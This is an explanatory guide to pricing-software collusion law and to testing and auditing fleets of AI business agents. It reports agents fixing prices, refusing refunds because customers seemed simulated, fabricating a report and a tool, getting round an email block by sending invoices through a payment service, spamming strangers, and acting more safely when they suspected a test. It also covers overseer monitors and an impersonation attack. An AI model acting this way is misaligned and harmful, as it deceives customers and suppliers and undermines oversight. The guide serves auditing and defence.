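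Competition law is hard to apply to software that learns alone. The Q-learning programs in the pricing experiments exchanged no messages and nobody had agreed to anything, so an investigator would find only parallel prices. But Turner's objection is weaker for software, because a court could order a company to delete a rival's last price from its program's memory, whereas it cannot make a manager forget that price. In Calvano and colleagues' simulation, deleting it removed most of the excess profit.

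### The cases so far

When people agree to fix prices, using software to carry out the agreement makes little legal difference. In 2015 David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon, agreed to plead guilty to fixing prices with other sellers and to pay a $20,000 fine. He had written code that made pricing software follow the agreed prices. A year later the UK's competition authority fined another online poster seller, Trod, £163,371 for a similar deal. The software's objective didn't cause the collusion in either case.

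Competition law is harder to apply to rivals that share a pricing service, because they may never have spoken to each other. RealPage, a Texas company, sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024 the US Department of Justice sued it, alleging that it used landlords' private data to help their competitors set rents.

The settlement terms filed in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) bar RealPage from using one landlord's private data to recommend rents to another, with a narrow exception for buildings that lack their own data. RealPage can train its models on such data only if the data is at least a year old and doesn't come from active leases. None of the models may identify effects more local than a state. A monitor can inspect the code for three years, and the terms last seven years unless the department ends them early.

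Some of the terms change the optimiser. The software must not lower a building's target number of leases, which would be like a taxi company leaving cars idle. Limits on daily price changes must be the same for increases and decreases. Suppose the software could raise a $2,000 rent by up to 5% a day but cut it by only 2%. A full rise followed by a full cut would leave the rent at $2,058, so even random swings in demand could push rents up. Any operator can check its own fleet for unequal limits like these.

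A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon, 2026, *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*). When the deal was announced, Fortune (2025) reported that RealPage would pay no damages and admit no wrongdoing. A lawyer for RealPage said the Justice Department was willing to "bless the legality" of its product changes. But WSOC-TV reported that North Carolina's own case was continuing. According to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*, a group of states asked the court to reject RealPage's argument that the federal deal makes their claims moot.

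Landlords have paid as well. LivCor settled with nine states for $7 million, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026). In a separate suit by renters against RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators, a court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to Strupp's *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (2026). The settling companies deny wrongdoing, so the settlements don't establish that the software was illegal.

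Sharing a supplier isn't enough by itself to break competition law. In August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels that used the same pricing software, Rainmaker. *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?* (Gardner and Londoño, 2026), published by the libertarian Cato Institute, takes this as proof that a shared tool needn't be collusive. That conclusion is probably right, but the ruling is weak support for it, because the guests who sued had dropped their claim of a conspiracy among the hotels before the appeal. The paper also notes that another appeals court has revived a case about hotels in Atlantic City, where private data is at issue.

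A company can also raise a price alone and bet that its rivals will follow. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon did this with an algorithm called Project Nessie, which predicted where other online shops would match a price rise. The FTC says Amazon made more than $1 billion this way. Amazon says the project was meant to stop price matching from driving prices unsustainably low, and that it scrapped Nessie years ago.

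A profit goal strongly favours betting that rivals will follow a price rise. Suppose a shop buys an item for $15 and sells 1,000 a day at $20, for a daily profit of $5,000. At $21, it would sell 970 a day and make $5,820 if its rivals followed, or sell 700 and make $4,200 if they didn't. If the shop reverses a failed rise after one day, it risks a single loss of $800 to gain $820 a day. When a successful rise lasts 100 days, the bet is profitable on average as long as the chance that rivals follow is above about 1%.

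Because Nessie involved no agreement, the FTC relies on its power to stop unfair methods of competition. In 2024 Judge John Chun refused to dismiss the claim. He will hear the whole case without a jury from March 29, 2027, according to Rhodes (2026), *Amazon and FTC file final answers before March 29, 2027*. Most of the case is about Amazon's rules for other sellers. The trial date could slip, since Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over postponing it. A win for the FTC on Nessie would mean that a company can break the law by using its own software's predictions, even without an agreement with rivals.

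No court appears to have decided a case about programs that learned to keep prices high on their own. An operator whose program does this probably faces less legal risk than one that shares private data. Its risk would be greater if its staff had found that the program punishes price cuts and left it running.

### Laws on pricing software

Some US states have passed laws aimed at the software itself:

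| Law | In force from | Whom it binds | What it forbids |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, AB 325 | January 1, 2026 | Users and suppliers of a pricing tool that two or more parties use and that draws on competitors' data | Using or supplying the tool as part of an agreement to restrain trade, or coercing others to adopt its prices |
| New York, rents | December 15, 2025 | Landlords and their software suppliers | Knowingly or recklessly setting rents with software that combines several landlords' data to recommend them |
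| Connecticut, rents | January 1, 2026 | Users of rent-setting software | Setting rents with software that analyses competitors' private data |
| New York, personalised prices | November 10, 2025 | Businesses that use customers' personal data to set individual prices | Doing so without telling the customer |

California's law matters most for commercial fleets because it covers every industry and applies to both public and private data. Two shops that rent the same pricing agent and let it watch each other's prices count as using a shared tool. They break the law only if there is also an agreement or coercion, but an agreement is now easier to allege because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts in the complaint that tend to rule out independent action. A program that only one company uses isn't a shared tool, so the law does little about independent learning.

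New York's law on rents goes further, because a landlord can break it just by following the software's recommendations, even if the data behind them is public.

### Whether the law should go further

People who want stricter rules argue that courts tolerate parallel pricing partly because they expect cartels to collapse. Pricing software makes collapse less likely because it can detect a price cut within minutes and respond every time. Where rivals share a pricing service, a court also has something specific to ban, which answers Turner's objection.

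Gardner and Londoño think existing law is enough. They argue that pricing software helps small companies compete with large ones, and that the experiments found collusion only under special conditions, such as few sellers and no new entrants. They would rather make markets easier to enter, for example by relaxing the zoning rules that stop landlords from building.

Gardner and Londoño are right that market structure matters, since adding sellers reduced the profit gain in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. But the German petrol stations raised their margins in a real market, so the concern doesn't rest on simulations alone. RealPage is also a limited success for existing law because, as Gardner and Londoño acknowledge, a settlement binds only the parties that sign it.

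*Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* proposes requiring agents to pass a test before they make market decisions. It argues that the law tolerates tacit collusion only because people find it hard to sustain, and that an agent can collude without leaving any evidence that its owner wanted it to. It therefore recommends that the law assume a company using such an agent intends to collude, unless the company can show from the agent's behavior that it competes.

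In the test, the agent would set prices against copies of itself, agents known to collude and agents known to compete. To pass, it would need both a low profit gain and prices near the competitive level, so an agent that earned low profits only because it priced erratically would fail. Examiners would keep the test markets off the internet and change them often. Changing the agent's prompt or training it further would void the certificate.

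That last rule makes sense given how much one sentence in a prompt changed GPT-4's prices, but companies edit prompts often, so a certificate might not last long. The presumption of intent goes too far, since GPT-5.4 priced competitively when told to avoid collusion. The paper also raises, but doesn't fully solve, the problem that an agent could recognise the test, compete during it and collude afterwards, much as Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced their emissions only during tests.

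### Who answers for an agent's misconduct

The agents in the Harvard vending study cheated customers and fixed prices although nobody had asked them to. Soltes told the Harvard Gazette that responsibility might lie with the company that deployed the agent, the developer of the model, or the manager who chose to use it.

The company that deploys an agent will usually be the first held responsible for what it does. The European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors treat a pricing algorithm like an employee or consultant under the company's control, so a company can't escape liability by blaming the algorithm. Similarly, in 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a discounted fare, although the airline denied responsibility for what the chatbot had written. A court would therefore probably treat a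 price-fixing deal between two companies' agents as a deal between the companies, though this seems to be untested.

The developer's share of responsibility should depend on what it built and what it knew. RealPage built a product for setting rents, and it faced many of the same claims as its customers. The developer of a general-purpose model is further removed from the conduct, because the operator chooses the profit goal and the tools. But conduct in Vending-Bench also depended on the model, so the developer still bears some responsibility. A developer that knows its model tends to join cartels should at least warn the companies that buy it.

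Soltes suggests that the most straightforward answer may be to hold managers responsible, on the assumption that they will supervise the agents. But Soltes also says that much of the promised saving disappears if a person has to approve every decision. Suppose an agent makes 240 decisions a day and each takes two minutes to check. Checking them all would take eight hours, a full-time job. Checking only messages to competitors, refused refunds and unusually large price changes would take a manager half an hour if there were 15 of these a day.

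It would be fairer to hold managers responsible for what they control, including the objective, the agent's tools and their own response to warnings. A manager who sets a target that no agent can reach honestly is more to blame than one whose agent misbehaves despite sensible limits.

Soltes says reasoning logs can read like evidence of *mens rea*, the "guilty mind" element of a crime. If an employee had written Claude Opus 5's remark in Vending-Bench that price-fixing could violate the Sherman Act, it would be strong evidence of intent. It is weaker evidence when a model writes it, because the steering experiment changed a model's prices without making its reasoning look more or less collusive. The logs are better evidence of what people knew. If a manager reads such a remark in March and the agent is still fixing prices in June, a court will scrutinize the manager much more closely.

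### What to settle before launch

The operator should first list every data source the agents will use and mark those that are private to a competitor. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2026) against Willow Bridge, a property company, is a useful model because it sets rules for a user of pricing software. It would generally bar Willow Bridge from using software that draws on other landlords' private data to recommend rents or train its model, unless the software meets RealPage's settlement terms. Data wouldn't count as private just because it requires a paid subscription.

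Next, the operator should get its supplier to state in writing which competitors use the same product and whether their data or notes help train or tune it. Willow Bridge would have to obtain a certificate of compliance from any supplier other than RealPage or its resellers. It also couldn't agree with rivals on which product to use, use a product that pays it to accept recommended rents, or attend RealPage's user meetings. Any operator would be wise to follow the first two of these rules and to keep its staff from discussing prices at a supplier's events.

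Agents rarely need to write to competitors, so software outside the agent should block such messages unless a person approves them. Incoming messages are also a risk. The Eturas case of 2016 concerned a message that the administrator of a Lithuanian travel booking system sent to travel agencies about capping their online discounts. The EU's Court of Justice held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have joined the arrangement unless they distanced themselves from it, for example by objecting or reporting it. It is unclear whether a company counts as knowing about a message that only its AI agent has read. The safest course is to forward anything from a competitor about prices to a person who can reject it in writing.

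Finally, the operator should keep every version of the agents' objective and instructions, along with the date of each change, the reason for it and who approved it. It should also keep the agents' messages and the data behind each price. These records could hurt the company in court, but they may also be its only way to show that it set its prices independently. In October 2025 a California court ended a case against Yardi, another maker of rent-setting software, after evidence about its code showed that the software didn't use competitors' confidential data to recommend rents.

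## Testing a fleet before launch and auditing it in service

An operator can find many of an objective's faults before they reach customers. The operator first lists the ways an agent could game the objective, chooses a counter-metric for each, and simulates the fleet facing rivals and losses. The operator then launches a small part of the fleet, compares it with a group given a fixed task, and uses the results to decide whether to expand the launch or withdraw it.

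A hypothetical chain of 400 convenience shops, each in a different town, wants AI agents to set prices, write discount labels and answer refund requests, with the goal of increasing profit. Each shop sells $20,000 of goods a week at a 25% margin, for a weekly gross profit of $5,000.

### Listing the ways to cheat

A good way to start the list is to ask shop staff how they would raise profit if nobody checked. The chain ends up with five items:

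| How an agent could raise profit | Counter-metric | Limit |
|---|---|---|
| Keep prices high because a rival's program does the same | Extra gain in margin in towns where a rival uses pricing software | 2 percentage points |
| Agree on prices with a rival | Price agreements found in messages | None |
| Invent a higher "was" price for a discount label | False labels in a random sample of 300 | None |
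| Refuse or ignore valid refund requests | Valid requests unpaid after a week | 2% |
| Overcharge regular customers until they leave | Loyalty-card holders who return within a month | 3 points below the fixed-task group |

The chain should write down the limits before the first test, while nobody has a result to defend. The figures should come from records that the agents can't edit, such as till data and the mail server's log.

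Measuring the harm itself also matters, because an agent may find another way to cause it. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes seven agents that each received $300, a computer and an instruction to make as much money as possible. One of them, running on Qwen 3.8, reached the limit on its email account, bought a second email service and was blocked there too. It then sent strangers 50 invoices, worth $12,350, for work they hadn't ordered, because the payment company would email the invoices for it. A count of the agent's own emails would have fallen at that point, which would have looked like an improvement.

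### Simulating rivals and losses

The simulated rivals should include copies of the chain's own agent, a seller that keeps undercutting it, and a seller that proposes a cartel by email. The chain should also run the test from the pricing experiments that forces a price cut.

Some of the simulated shops should lose money however well the agent runs them. Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) report in *Claude Coke* that businesses run by agents often went bankrupt in their simulation. They warn that pressure to recover losses can change which tools an agent chooses, and that some of the available ways to recover them, such as dark web activities, are harmful.

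The chain decides to run 300 simulated years with ordinary rents and 300 with rents that no honest agent could cover. It will continue only if no agent agrees on prices with a rival. Andon Labs paid $104 per simulated year to run GPT-6 Sol on Vending-Bench, and at that rate the 600 years would cost about $62,000. With Claude Opus 5.5, at $476 a year, they would cost about $286,000.

### What counts as a lie

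Under Andon Labs' rule, a false statement is a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context (the text it was working from) or its reasoning shows invention. For example, Grok 4.7 asked a wholesaler to match a price of $2.45 when the wholesaler's real price was $2.55. Two steps later, it told another supplier that it was already getting the $2.45. The rule leaves out a lot of conduct that harms people:

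| Conduct | A lie under the rule? |
|---|---|
| Quoting an invented price while the real one is in context | Yes |
| Quoting a wrong price after the invoice has dropped out of context | No, unless the reasoning shows invention |
| Giving a true but irrelevant reason for refusing a refund | No |
| Keeping unpaid goods and saying nothing | No |
| Refusing to join a cartel, then matching its prices | No |

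The second row means that a cheaper agent could look more honest. If the chain shortened its agents' context to save money, old invoices would drop out sooner and fewer false prices would count as lies, even though suppliers would be misled just as often.

*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) uses a broader definition that doesn't depend on intent, under which an agent is deceptive if it systematically tries to make someone believe something false, even using only true statements. In the paper's simulated workplace, some agents learned from private messages that their employee refused to work with a colleague, and another agent then pressed them for reasons. Of the 135 agents on open-weight models that tried to avoid the colleague, 107 made false claims or gave a true consideration as if it were the real reason.

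In their reasoning, the agents often acknowledged evidence against a claim and still concluded that the claim wasn't false. An agent that convinces itself this way may never write anything that shows it made the claim up. An auditor who relies on the reasoning alone would miss the lie, though the facts may still be in the agent's context.

The last row in the table comes from NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing*. Fable 5 told a rival that it wouldn't enter any agreement to fix prices, but in its private reasoning it favoured matching the rivals' higher prices. What it told the rival may have been true. Andon Labs reports unpaid goods, refused refunds and cartels separately, so the gaps matter most when someone compares models only by their lies.

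The chain should count all false or misleading statements that helped the company at an outsider's expense, and separately count those the agent demonstrably knew were false. If only the first count is high, better records or a longer context may fix the problem. If both are high, the chain probably needs a different model or objective. The reviewers shouldn't know whether a message came from an agent or from the fixed-task group.

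### How many runs are enough

In internal business simulations, Andon Labs found that Claude Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Claude Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. The difference could be due to chance.

Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would split the cartels at least this unevenly between Fable 5 and Opus 4.8. Cartels formed in 13 of the 24 runs. If the choice of model made no difference, all 2,496,144 ways of choosing which 13 runs had cartels would be equally likely. In 124,224 of them, or 5.0%, at least nine of the cartels are in Fable 5's group, and in another 124,224 at least nine are in Opus 4.8's. Adding the two gives a two-sided p-value of 0.0995.

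A one-sided test, which counts only splits against Fable 5, gives a p-value of 0.0498, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. This test is arguably justified because Andon Labs ran these simulations after Fable 5 had started every cartel in five earlier games. But a result that is significant only under the more favourable test is weak evidence. If the true rates are 75% and 33%, about 26 runs per model would give an 80% chance of a two-sided p-value below 0.05.

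Fable 5 also sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did, so it had more chances to collude. Its rate of coordinating with rivals per email was more than double, which implies at least twelve times as many coordination emails in total. The rate per email is a better measure of the model's tendencies, but customers are affected by the rate per shop.

A clean record is even easier to misread. If collusion happens in 9.5% of runs, 30 runs in a row will still be clean one time in twenty, because 0.905³⁰ is 0.05. The table uses the same calculation for other numbers of runs:

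| Runs with no collusion | Highest plausible rate | Shops affected in a fleet of 400 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 22% | 88 |
| 30 | 9.5% | 38 |
| 100 | 3% | 12 |
| 300 | 1% | 4 |

This is why the chain wants 300 runs of each kind. The runs have to be independent. As Taraz and colleagues point out, agents that interact in the same run aren't separate samples, so 30 four-agent games count as 30 runs, not 120. If an agent colludes and the chain changes the agent's instructions, the chain should repeat all 600 runs. Rerunning only the failures would hide any new problem the change caused.

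### Agents that think the customers aren't real

In one run, Fable 5 wrote that it could reasonably skip paying a refund "since customers are part of the simulation anyway". It may have reasoned this way only because nobody would be hurt, and would have paid a real customer, in which case simulations overstate misconduct. Or it may have used the simulation as an excuse to keep the money, in which case it would find a different excuse in a real shop.

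Some of Fable 5's other behavior fits the second reading better. According to Andon Labs, it called price-fixing unethical and illegal "even in a simulation", then considered it later in the same run under the name "market stabilization". It also refused to commit insurance fraud, although the victims would also have been imaginary. Andon Labs speculates that the model's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the act.

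Simulation awareness can also make an agent more careful. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 sometimes justified collusion by pointing to the simulation, and at other times avoided it because collusion might be penalized in the simulation.

Evidence from real businesses is mixed. In MMM-Bench, Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter the false birth date because it was "a false statement about identity", according to Faisal. But the Qwen agent billed real people. It considered whether this was too aggressive and decided that it was "a legitimate sales action", without using the excuse that it was in a simulation. These are different models from Fable 5, so neither case settles how Fable 5 would treat a real customer.

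An agent may behave better when it recognises a test of its honesty, as *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) warns. In *SayDo* (2026), a test of models that control robots, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the hazardous episodes where it suspected an evaluation and in 39% of those where it didn't. The difference could partly reflect which episodes made it suspicious.

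The chain can test whether its agent refuses refunds because it believes the customers are simulated or only uses that as an excuse. It gives the agent the same 500 valid refund requests in two forms. In the first, the instructions state that the customers are simulated. In the second, the agent sees the original conversations from the chain's shops and writes the next reply, which the chain doesn't send. If the agent refuses 60% of the requests in the first form and almost none in the second, its belief about the customers affects its decisions. If it still refuses 55% in the second form but now cites company policy, it was using the simulation as an excuse.

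Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, used this kind of replay at OpenAI. They took past ChatGPT conversations, had a new model write the next reply, and compared its rate of misbehavior with the rate after release. Where rates of disallowed content changed by at least half, replay predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a set of deliberately difficult prompts. The models suspected they were being tested about as rarely during replay as in normal use.

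Replay predicted exact rates less reliably. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five, but one form of cheating was 21 times as common after GPT-5.4's release as predicted. The chain has a 2% limit for unpaid refunds, so it should allow for a fivefold error and require at most 0.4% in the replay, or 2 refusals in 500. Replaying single replies also can't show whether an agent will become less careful over months, as the agents in the Harvard vending study did.

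### The first 40 shops

The chain now picks 80 shops for an eight-week trial, half of them in towns where a rival uses pricing software. In each kind of town, it randomly chooses half the shops to get an agent. The others get a fixed task, which is to charge the prices on a list that people update weekly and pay every refund request that comes with a receipt. Anyone who can stop the fleet can also end the trial.

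Here are the invented results:

| Measure | Fixed task | Agent | Within the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Margin, no rival with pricing software | 25.0% | 26.5% | No limit set |
| Margin, rival with pricing software | 25.0% | 31.0% | No, the extra gain is 4.5 points |
| Price agreements | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| False labels, out of 300 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Valid refunds unpaid after a week | 1.0% | 1.6% | Yes |
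| Regular customers who return | 72% | 70% | Yes |

If sales stay the same, the agents earn an average of $750 more per shop each week, a rise of 15%. The towns where a rival uses pricing software account for 80% of that gain, but a manager who saw only the average would launch the agents everywhere.

If margins typically vary by 2 points between shops, the 4.5-point difference has a margin of error of about 1.8 points, so chance is very unlikely to explain it. The difference still doesn't prove tacit collusion, since those towns may be larger and give the agent more data. The simulation could have missed a problem because the real rivals use different software.

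The chain should therefore withdraw the agents from those towns until it knows how they respond to a rival's price cut. In the other towns, the gain is $300 a week per shop, with a margin of error of about $250. That's good enough to widen the launch, first to 60 shops and then to 180 of the 200. The last 20 should stay on the fixed task permanently. The chain would give up roughly $312,000 a year, but without those shops it couldn't tell a change in the agents from a change in the economy.

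The trial covers only about six shop-years. An event that happens once in 100 shop-years has a 6% chance of appearing during the trial, so the chain has to keep monitoring the fleet after launch.

### Reading the logs

Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025) also describes how the company audited its seven office machines, which had more than 500 users. Its staff could read almost every customer conversation. Overseer agents checked the agents' messages, reasoning and actions for misconduct in real time. To save money, the company showed each overseer only a short window of messages, and it overlapped the windows to avoid splitting important exchanges. From time to time, a reasoning model read the full history in much longer pieces. People also had to approve purchases.

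Auditors can spot an abusive message from a short excerpt of a transcript, but they often need more context to spot a lie. When an Andon Labs employee asked one agent for a safety inspection report that didn't exist, the agent supplied a date, findings and a link. The reply looks normal by itself, but the agent's reasoning shows that it had no such file and considered how to make a realistic link.

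Sometimes the auditors couldn't tell deception from forgetting. Another agent, running on GPT-5, claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon shopping carts and described it in detail, but it had no such tool. It stood by the claim when an employee challenged it, which makes an innocent mistake less likely.

The purchase check mattered most when someone copied an Andon Labs employee's Slack profile and persuaded an agent to resell MacBooks for $5 each. No order went through, because a person had to place it. Customers tried to trick the agents several times a day, which gave Andon Labs a lot of free testing but made its shops less typical.

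A bigger fleet sends more messages than staff can read. For example, 180 shops that each send 50 messages a day send 9,000 in total. Suppose 1% of these are misleading, and an overseer catches 80% of those but also wrongly flags 2% of the honest ones. It will flag 72 misleading messages and about 178 honest ones, so most of its reports will be false alarms. People should check the flagged messages before anyone uses the count to judge the fleet.

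Auditors should also read a random sample of messages that the overseer had no part in choosing. If they read 300 a day, they will almost certainly find a problem that affects 1% of messages. If one shop sends 27 misleading messages a day and the rest send none, they have only about a 60% chance of catching any on a given day, but over 99% in a week. Extra checks on refused refunds and loss-making shops are worthwhile too, but the chain should exclude them when it estimates the overall rate of problems.

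### Complaints, outside reports and repairs

The complaint threshold for raising an alarm should suit the size of the fleet. If a shop normally gets five complaints a week, it will get 12 or more by chance about once in 180 weeks. With 180 shops, an alarm set at 12 will go off falsely about once a week, which is manageable. An alarm set at 9 would go off falsely about 12 times a week. As with reports of scam ads, a fall in complaints may mean that customers have given up complaining, so the chain should phone a sample of those whose refunds the agents refused.

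Outsiders may notice a problem first. Bottleneck Labs recorded every message its agents sent, but it stopped the Qwen agent only after people wrote to complain about spam. Another of its agents, running on Grok 4.5, collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from a public forum and emailed many of them. One recipient, who was getting about three emails a day, started a public thread to ask if others were getting them too. Every message from the chain's agents should include a way to reach a person, and someone outside the commercial team should read the replies daily.

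After a repair, the chain should replay the original incident and variations on it, then track how often the fault recurs in service. Waymo's cars kept passing stopped school buses after the company had sent every car a fix, so an update alone is weak evidence that a fault is gone. The chain can work out how long to wait from the old rate. If the fault used to cause three incidents a month and is still present, a month without any would happen by luck only 5% of the time. If it caused one a month, the chain needs three months without an incident to be equally confident. Both calculations assume the shops are as busy as before.

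The chain also has to check whether the same harm continues in another form. If it finds a cartel and blocks emails to competitors, it should check margins in the affected towns as well as the mail log, because the agents may keep prices just as high without writing to anyone.
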